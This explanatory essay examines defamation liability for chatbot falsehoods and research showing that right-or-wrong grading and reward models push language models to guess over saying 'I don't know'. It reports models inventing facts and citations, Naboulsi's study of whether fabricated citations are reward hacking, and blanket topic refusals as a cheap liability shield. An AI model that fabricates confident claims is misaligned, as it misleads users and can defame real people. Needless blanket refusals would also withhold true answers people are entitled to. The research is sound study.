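# Legal liability for false AI statements and the incentive to say "I don't know"

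## Hallucination, confidence and defamation: the terms needed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts. A falsehood about a real person may be defamatory, and that person may sue the company that runs the model. Several people and businesses have done so since 2023. Companies tend to change what costs them money, so legal liability could plausibly reduce the number of falsehoods. It is harder to tell whether it would do so by getting models to say "I don't know" at the right moments.

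Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Dana Okafor, the treasurer of a small-town school, has been convicted of embezzlement. She has not. If the chatbot says so, the user gets a true answer, Okafor is unharmed and the company keeps a satisfied customer. But the chatbot may instead invent a conviction, replying that a county court found her guilty in 2016 of taking $48,000 from the school's accounts. The user then believes something false and may repeat it to other parents, and Okafor may lose her job. The company may face a lawsuit, even though the false reply seems more useful to the user than an admission of ignorance.

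The chatbot could also say "I don't know". The user then has to look up the court records, and the company's product seems a little less capable, but Okafor's reputation is unharmed. The chatbot would protect her equally well by declining to discuss any criminal accusations against named people, and the result for this user would be much the same. But on other questions, a blanket refusal also withholds answers that the model would have got right, such as one about the conviction of a treasurer whose trial was in the newspapers for a month.

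If Okafor did have a conviction, a chatbot that said she had none would mislead the school board that is about to renew her contract, and the school might be seriously harmed. Okafor, however, would be very unlikely to sue over an error in her favor. Defamation law creates liability only for the opposite mistake, falsely saying that she has a conviction.

### How a model comes to invent a conviction

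Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. To write, the model produces one word, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

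That is enough for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, but not for arbitrary facts. OpenAI compares this to an algorithm that sorts pet photos. With enough examples, it can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will let it determine a pet's birthday from a photo.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In a simplified setting where the facts follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate will be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, one should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Models make few errors on country capitals, which appear many times. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and many instances of "I don't know". Their examples of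 one-off facts include obituaries and the notes of town meetings, the kind of source where one would expect a school treasurer to be mentioned.

Another factor may make "yes" more likely in Okafor's case. Most text that puts a treasurer's name beside the words "convicted of embezzlement" is presumably about treasurers who were in fact convicted, so a likely-sounding continuation includes a court, a year and a sum.

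The second stage, post-training, uses rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the 2026 article, such methods reduce some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people comparing replies often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Developers also choose between models by their accuracy on tests that give a point for a lucky guess but none for "I don't know".

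### Hallucination, confidence, calibration and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a language model. Misspellings and wrong dates presented openly as guesses are not hallucinations. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in the autumn.

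Whether hallucinations can be eliminated depends partly on how they are defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one too, although Okafor would see a considerable difference between that and a false answer. OpenAI maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain, which assumes that an abstention is not a hallucination.

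Confidence is the model's probability that a given answer is correct, whether or not the model states it. Tone is a poor guide to confidence, since a model that gives three different birthdays in three attempts can hardly assign a high probability to any of them, however flatly it states each one. There is some evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that larger models estimate reasonably well whether they are right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and Kalai and colleagues cite work that found predictive signals both in models' answers about their own certainty and in their internal activations. However, a multiple-choice test differs greatly from an open question about an obscure treasurer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating how often they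 are correct.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Kalai and colleagues make the usual comparison with a weather forecaster, who should see rain on about 80% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 80%. Calibration is different from knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration can even be easier for a model with less knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

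Good calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, either. A model with no information about a person might correctly assign a probability of 1 in 365 to each possible birthday, yet still give one of the dates because it has no rule for when to withhold an answer.

A model abstains when it applies such a rule and declines to answer a question because its confidence in that particular answer is too low. It might abstain on a question about Okafor, since its training text contained almost nothing about him, but answer the same question about a treasurer whose trial was national news. Under topic-level refusal, the model declines both questions, whatever its confidence, because they concern crime and a named person. OpenAI's guidance for its own models ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Kalai and colleagues fairly call this ranking vague, since it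 doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and so how confident a model should be before it answers.

### What counts as defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company, communicated to someone else, that harms reputation. Lawyers call it libel when written and slander when spoken. In the United States, defamation law is mainly state law, so the details vary by state.

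Truth is a complete defence, and a statement that is wrong only in minor details still counts as true if its substance is right. An opinion that nobody could prove true or false, such as that Okafor is a jerk, is not defamatory. Both people and companies can sue. The statement need not name its subject. According to the Digital Media Law Project, an online legal guide for publishers, it is enough that people who know the person would recognise her, for example from "the treasurer of the school on Mill Street". The statement must make others think less of her, cause them to shun her, or injure her in her work; an insult alone is not enough.

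If the company counts as the speaker, a reply to a single user may be enough to qualify as communication to someone else, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum from the large American law firm Quinn Emanuel. The memorandum describes a real case much like Okafor's, in which ChatGPT told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a foundation. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025.

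Among the replies to the question about Okafor, only the invented conviction fits the definition. "I don't know" and a refusal assert nothing about her, and a false "no" would flatter her. A hedged accusation is less clear-cut. The Digital Media Law Project warns that adding "in my opinion" to a factual claim generally does not make it a protected opinion, and the same objection seems to apply to "I'm not certain, but I believe she was convicted." A model that repeats the accusation with a hedge may therefore be little safer for the company than one that repeats it without.

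A successful plaintiff recovers compensation, which can cover lost wages and also humiliation and mental anguish. Courts sometimes add punitive damages.

### Fault, and who has to prove how much

In the United States, a plaintiff must also show that the publisher was at fault. The Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault* contrasts this with other countries, where a publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement however careful it was. The rule for private individuals comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had shot dead. A magazine called Gertz a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record, and its managing editor made no effort to check the claims. The Court held that states could set their own standard of liability for statements about private individuals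 like Gertz, as long as they did not impose liability without fault.

Most states settled on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Whether a publisher was negligent depends on how much research it did, how trustworthy its sources were and whether it tried to verify a doubtful claim.

Public officials and public figures must meet a much stricter test, called actual malice. They must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth, whether or not the publisher acted out of spite. The Supreme Court justified the difference on the grounds that prominent people can more easily reply in public and have usually chosen the exposure.

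It isn't obvious which group Okafor belongs to. Courts have applied the term "public official" to people in quite junior government jobs, and the Digital Media Law Project's examples include the supervisor of a county ski centre. If her school is public and she controls its money, a company could argue that she must prove actual malice. For simplicity, this example assumes that the school is private and that she is a private figure.

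Actual malice and negligence are both hard to apply to a sentence that no employee saw before the user did. Actual malice depends on whether the publisher doubted the statement. A model's low confidence does not show that the company had doubts, because the company did not know what the model would write. Quinn Emanuel also finds it implausible that a system predicting its next word "knew" or doubted anything. *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, by Wang and Musser, uses the arguments in the Walters case to show the difficulty with negligence. OpenAI argued that no human can monitor a chatbot's replies in real time. If that is a sufficient defense, people have no remedy even when the company knows that its chatbot keeps repeating an accusation. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew that its model hallucinates, but by that standard hardly any company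 could release a language model.

### Liability as a price on harm

One common way to think about liability, especially among economists, is as a price. A company that must pay for the damage its product does has a reason to spend money on prevention, up to the point where more prevention would cost more than the damage it averts. Suppose that one invented conviction in 10,000 leads to a claim, and that a claim costs the company $200,000 in damages and lawyers' fees. Each invented conviction then carries an expected cost of $20. A safeguard that prevents one for $5 is worth buying and a safeguard that prevents one for $50 is not. (The figures are made up. Nobody has good ones.)

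A company can face too little or too much liability for its chatbot's false statements. Most people whom a chatbot defames in a private conversation will presumably never hear of it, so the company pays for only part of the harm. It also receives only part of the benefit of a true answer. A school board may save a fortune by learning of someone's real conviction before giving them control of its accounts, but the chatbot's maker earns a subscription fee at most. If a company must pay for false statements and earns little from true ones, its least expensive option may be to have the chatbot decline to answer.

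Long before chatbots, the Supreme Court warned in *Gertz* that making publishers guarantee their facts "may lead to intolerable self-censorship". Allowing truth as a defense does not solve the problem, because an editor who believes a story but isn't sure of proving it in court may drop it. The Court also admitted that the actual malice rule, its remedy in cases brought by public figures, prevents many deserving victims of falsehoods from winning.

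A company that wants to avoid liability for Okafor's invented conviction has much the same choice as that editor. It can train its model to answer when confidence is high and abstain when it is low, which would also help people who ask about birthdays or drug doses. Or it can have the model refuse questions about crimes and named people, which requires no improvement in calibration. Either approach would protect Okafor, but it is still unclear which would cost the company less once it faces liability.

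## Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none responded that it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in three steps. Pretraining produces a model that writes falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Post-training could teach the model to withhold them, but tests that mark answers only as right or wrong never reward it for doing so. Developers use those tests to decide which models and training methods to keep. The claims about pretraining and grading are mathematical and hold up well under their assumptions. The claim about developers is empirical, and there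 is much less evidence for it.

### Falsehoods from error-free text

A model trained only on true statements can still write false ones. To write only true statements, it must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, and for some facts the training text doesn't make that possible. Kalai and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem.

Imagine a test with two equal heaps of statements. One heap comes from the same source as the training text and contains only truths. The other is a random selection of plausible falsehoods. The test-taker has to sort the statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement: a probability above a certain cut-off counts as "valid" and anything else as "invalid". If there are V valid statements and E plausible falsehoods, the cut-off is 1/E. The theorem relates the model's mistakes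 in this test to the falsehoods it produces when it writes:

falsehood rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ (delta), is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The proof treats the two possible mistakes separately. If the model counts a falsehood as valid, it writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. The falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the falsehood rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model counts many true statements as invalid, each has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they have at most V/E. But when δ is small, the model gives about as much total probability to everything below the 1/E cut-off as the training text does. Little of that can go to the true statements, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

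Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about Okafor's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model, as a test-taker, rejects them all. It is right about the wrong dates and mistaken about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is twice that rate minus V/E, which is 1/364, and δ, which is zero, so the falsehood rate is at least 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

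Under the theorem, a model can avoid errors only if δ is large. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine another error-free model, a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached that replies "I don't know" to anything else. Both models imitate the training text very poorly, and pretraining rewards good imitation. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to push δ towards zero.

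Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, but δ measures how far a model's output departs from its training text. An assistant that abstains far more often than writers do in ordinary text could have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the usual sense. The theorem therefore describes models fresh from pretraining and doesn't rule out a chatbot that never hallucinates.

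### Why little-known people are the hard case

For facts that follow no pattern, the floor on a pretrained model's falsehood rate comes from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only ones to answer their particular question. With a probability of at least 99%, according to Kalai and colleagues,

falsehood rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The corrections matter for small training sets. Suppose again that 20% of birthdays appear only once. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they take off about one percentage point (leaving δ aside), so the floor is 19%. With a million examples they take off more than 12 points, and the floor is below 8%.

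This claim rests on an estimator of Alan Turing's, not on the idea that models forget what they have seen only once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, then roughly a fifth of her future sightings will be of species she has never seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the questions drawn from the same mix will concern birthdays that never appeared. The model can only guess at those. Real users don't ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The preprint acknowledges this and suggests that the mismatch would make error rates even higher.

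Okafor's birthday may not appear on any page, whereas a celebrity's appears on many. The bound is therefore most worrying for questions about private individuals, who also need to prove less than public figures to win a defamation case.

Unlike a question about a birthday, "Was Okafor convicted of embezzlement?" has only one wrong answer, so the correction 2/E is larger than any possible singleton rate and the bound is uninformative. Convictions also follow a pattern that birthdays lack. Nearly all school treasurers have none, so a model could do very well by always answering "no". The mathematics therefore gives no particular reason to expect a chatbot to accuse Okafor. But if a reply begins to describe a conviction, thousands of combinations of court, year and sum are plausible, and all of them are false because she has no conviction.

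Models also hallucinate about facts that are not rare. Other texts usually mention a published book or article many times, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet invented references are a notorious hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The preprint gives a simpler example of a model poorly suited to its task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, probably because it processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. A later DeepSeek model that spells the word out before answering gets it right.

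### A guess never loses when errors cost nothing

Post-training could teach the model to abstain where pretraining has left it guessing. Whether it does so depends on what it rewards. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's confidence in an answer is p, then:

answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points on average, and abstaining earns 0,

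so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

If a question has a right answer among a finite number of plausible replies, at least one reply has a probability above zero of being correct, so some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Over 10,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will score about 27 points and give more than 9,900 false dates, while a model that abstains will score zero. An accuracy ranking places the guesser slightly higher because it doesn't deduct points for false dates.

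This holds for any model, including one that can search the web. A search may find the court records and settle the question about Okafor, but if it finds nothing, the scoring rule still favors a guess.

The assumptions fail when a test counts "I don't know" as the correct answer to some questions. For example, BBQ, a test for social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The assumptions also fail when a question has no right answer, such as the year of Okafor's nonexistent conviction. No guess can earn a point on such a question, but a test that doesn't penalize errors still gives the model no reason to say "I don't know".

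Students guess on such exams too. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also learn outside school, where inventing a birthday soon leads to embarrassment, whereas developers evaluate language models mainly by exams. Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. With a penalty, guessing raises a student's expected score only above a certain level of confidence.

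### The scores that developers use

The proof identifies the best strategy for earning points, but it doesn't show whether developers build models to follow it. To find out what the influential tests reward, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards (public rankings of models), mostly as they stood in June 2025. Together, the leaderboards used ten tests, or benchmarks, on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to repairing real software.

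Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An invented answer could therefore still score higher than "I don't know".

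Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their prominence. One of the leaderboards belongs to a collection with hundreds of tests, some of which give credit for abstaining, and another stopped updating in 2025. But Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of the same benchmarks, so the sample probably reflects what developers pay attention to. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. Calibration error is useful, but it doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

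SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, records abstentions separately from errors. Developers often quote accuracy as the headline figure, which its creators did not intend, and accuracy alone does not distinguish errors from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule, then asked them again, telling the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

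| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, even though it gives nearly four times as many false answers. When GPT-5-mini answers, it is right about 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answers almost everything and overtakes o4-mini on accuracy. It attempts about 62 more questions in every hundred but gets only about six more right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided an error. Figures that Kalai and colleagues published on OpenAI's website in 2025 show a slightly smaller difference between the models, with accuracy of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for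 the newer model, and error rates of 75% and 26%.

This comparison shows that accuracy can rank a less reliable model higher. But it is weak evidence that developers select models by accuracy, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy. The newer model presumably did better on other tests. Developers clearly consider other measures too. OpenAI advertises its latest models' lower hallucination rates, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

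Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimize benchmark scores throughout a model's development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four have worked at OpenAI and are in a position to know. But they don't document any case in which a company rejected a more honest model because it scored lower. Their closest evidence is an experiment in which a simple safeguard against hallucination reduced errors in four leading models but also lowered their accuracy. A company that cared mainly about accuracy would find that safeguard unattractive.

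### Do the tests cause the guessing?

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Models start guessing in pretraining, before anyone tests them, and a leaderboard can affect guessing only through the developer's choices. On this account, the tests mainly fail to discourage guessing that has already begun.

Right-or-wrong grading can also serve directly as the training signal. Many developers now use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer to a math or coding problem and rewards the model if the answer is correct. Neither a wrong answer nor "I don't know" receives a reward. Experimenters can change this grading and observe the effect on the model.

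In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained several copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy earned 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for "I don't know", which the instructions always allowed. The copies differed only in how many points they lost for a wrong solution, apart from some minor settings for the copy without a penalty.

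The copy that lost no points for a wrong answer almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Copies that lost 1, 2 or 5 points got fewer than 2% wrong. They learned to abstain mostly on the hard puzzles, skipping 60–95% of those and 5–10% of the easy ones. A penalty of 20 points was so high that the copy abstained on every puzzle. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model and difficult mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 points reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems.

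This is good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards in training can cause guessing. It is less certain how far this extends to a commercial chatbot's claims about people, because the models were small and a program can check the solution to a logic puzzle far more easily than whether a school treasurer has a criminal record.

The habit also seems hard to remove afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, which loses heavily under that scoring. Kalai and colleagues found that four newer models mostly abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, so this may be changing.

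Other evidence suggests that many models fail to use information they already have about whether a question is answerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model began its reply, they compared the strength of its tendency to start an answer with that of its tendency to start an abstention. The difference between the two distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

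Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components inside each model. Some, mostly in the earlier layers, favoured answering, and others in later layers counteracted them too weakly. The researchers trained a simple separate program to read those components and decide whether the model should answer, and it was right 12 percentage points more often than the model itself. So a model could abstain more sensibly without learning any new facts. The experiment doesn't show why the tendency to answer is so strong. Rewards for guessing would explain it, but so might training text in which people seldom say they don't know.

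*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate lack of knowledge from bad incentives, and its results were mixed. Naboulsi put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some fresh from pretraining and others at later stages. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, which is hard to explain if post-training only fails to remove a problem left over from pretraining. Explicitly asking for citations made the post-trained models invent far more of them, but did not have this effect on the original pretrained models.

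Some of Naboulsi's questions had a real source too obscure for a model to be likely to recall, and others had no source. A model that invents citations only because it cannot produce a real one should do so about equally often in both cases. If rewards cause the fabrication, the rates should differ. Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions that most encouraged it, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that a reward for fabrication is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, since simply following a request for sources might produce the same behavior. An experiment that changed the reward during training, as Mohamadi and colleagues did for puzzles, would provide stronger evidence.

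### Do people want to hear "I don't know"?

Training might still reward guessing even if every leaderboard penalized errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. If reward models favor confident falsehoods, changing the rules of public benchmarks won't by itself change that.

There is considerable evidence that reward models and human raters penalize expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic statements 0.82, and statements expressing doubt −1.86. Human judgments followed a similar pattern. The replies that people rejected contained slightly more expressions of certainty than the replies they chose, which suggests that raters dislike doubt more than they like emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*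 (2024) found that every reward model tested was biased towards replies that stated high confidence.

More recent reward models still have the problem. All those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored a wrong answer higher without a warning than with one, though a sensible grader would do the opposite. The paper also describes a correction that significantly reduced the bias in every model tested, so developers who want to fix this seem able to make progress. These studies mostly concern hedged answers. A reward model might treat a plain "I don't know" differently, but it would be surprising if it scored a reply with no answer much higher than a hedged one.

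Developers might not want to fix the bias toward guessing if their customers also prefer a guess to "I don't know." Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that users would stop using a model that often abstains. If he is right, a company that changed its grading would have a more honest model but fewer customers, and its competitors would have little reason to follow.

A user study supports part of his argument. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that abstentions reduced people's satisfaction, and that an explanation lessened the reduction but did not eliminate it. Even a system that abstained occasionally left users slightly less satisfied than one that always answered. A user may suspect that a specific answer is invented and still prefer it to no answer. Participants also rated the definite answers of a system that sometimes abstained as no more accurate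 than those of a system that never did.

However, a slight loss of satisfaction doesn't mean users will leave, and the comparison changes once people learn which answers were wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot's reply had been correct and then rated their willingness to use it again. Their average rating was 3.58 after a correct reply and 1.76 after an incorrect one. Their willingness to recommend the chatbot fell almost as sharply, from 3.32 to 1.6. The experiment didn't include abstentions, so it can't show that users would have preferred "I don't know". It does suggest that errors harm a company's business when its users find out about them.

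Users may often fail to find out that an AI's answer is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could skip, chosen so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to the advice almost never skipped a question. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

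Xing's objection is therefore strongest for falsehoods that the user can't easily detect, such as an invented conviction. A parent who asks about Okafor and reads that a court found her guilty in 2016 may be satisfied with the answer. Okafor is more likely to discover the mistake, but her low opinion of the chatbot doesn't affect its accuracy score, reward model or subscription revenue.

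## How a penalty for errors makes abstention pay

A test that deducts points for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's confidence in its best answer is p, then answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L points.

This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when p is larger than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

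p > L/(1 + L).

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold, t. Without a penalty, t is zero, so any guess that might be right has a better expected score than abstaining, as under accuracy grading. The table shows the threshold for several penalties, and the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Score at 60% confidence | Score at 80% | Score at 95% |
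|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% confident should therefore answer if an error costs 1 or 3 points, and abstain if it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold. That is a slip. The preprint's own formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives 3, as does the 2026 article, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

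Even a tiny penalty discourages guesses that are very unlikely to be right. A model with no information about Okafor's birthday has a confidence of 1 in 365 in any date, so abstaining is better if the penalty for an error is more than 1/364 of a point. Higher confidence thresholds require much larger penalties, with 9 points needed for a threshold of 90% and 99 points for a threshold of 99%. No penalty makes abstaining the better choice for a model that is rightly certain of its answer.

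Kalai and colleagues trace this rule to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with systems that may reject an item instead of classifying it. For example, a machine that reads handwritten digits might pass a smudged one to a clerk. If a misread digit costs far more than the clerk's time, the machine should pass more digits to the clerk.

An examiner can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, just as it should when errors lose 3 points and abstentions earn nothing.

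More generally, if an abstention is worth a points, the threshold becomes (L + a)/(1 + L). Suppose an error loses 1 point. The threshold falls from 50% to 40% if abstentions annoy users enough to be worth −0.2 points, and rises to 70% if they are worth 0.4. Abstentions may well be worth something when the model can try again. In one logic-puzzle experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question whenever a model abstained, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

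All of this assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, because the model has to identify doubtful answers before it can withhold them. Suppose a model is 90% confident in a batch of answers, but only 70% of them are right. With a penalty of 3, it will give those answers and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

The threshold also applies to a whole test. A model that never answers scores zero, and one that does answer scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds t.

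### Stating the penalty in the question

Researchers who penalize errors have usually applied the penalty only when adding up the scores, so the model can't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues call this a closed rubric. Under an open rubric, the question includes the scoring rule, for example that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

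Their main argument for open rubrics is that no single penalty suits every question. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for an elevator could kill someone. Developers are unlikely to agree on how heavily to penalize each kind of error. If the question states the penalty, they don't have to agree, because even an arbitrary penalty gives every model the same clear task.

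Under a closed rubric, which hides the penalty for errors, a cautious model scores lower than a bold one if the penalty is small and higher if it is large, so no model will be best under every penalty unless one is always right. With an open rubric, one model could guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. The preprint calls this ability behavioral calibration. An auditor can check for it by raising the stated threshold and comparing the error rates, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

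The weakness of open rubrics is that real users almost never state a penalty. A parent who asks whether Okafor has a conviction won't add that a false accusation loses 9 points. The chatbot has to infer that this error would be worse than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that closed rubrics with a suitable penalty for each question could test how well models judge the severity of errors. For claims about people, that ability seems to me more relevant, though harder to grade.

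### Four leading models that silence would have beaten

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested both kinds of rubric on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The benchmark suits this test well. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about.

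The experiment compared each model with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer; otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The figures without the safeguard are averages over the same two answers, so an unusually good pair can't favor either condition. A separate model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

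The safeguard relies on the tendency of a model with no real information to invent something different each time, as DeepSeek did when it gave three birthdays for Kalai. Two invented accounts of Okafor's conviction would probably name different courts and sums, so the model would abstain. But two replies that said only "Yes, she was convicted" would agree and pass the check. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that checks based on agreement can miss errors that a model makes consistently.

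Each cell in the table gives the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
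| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

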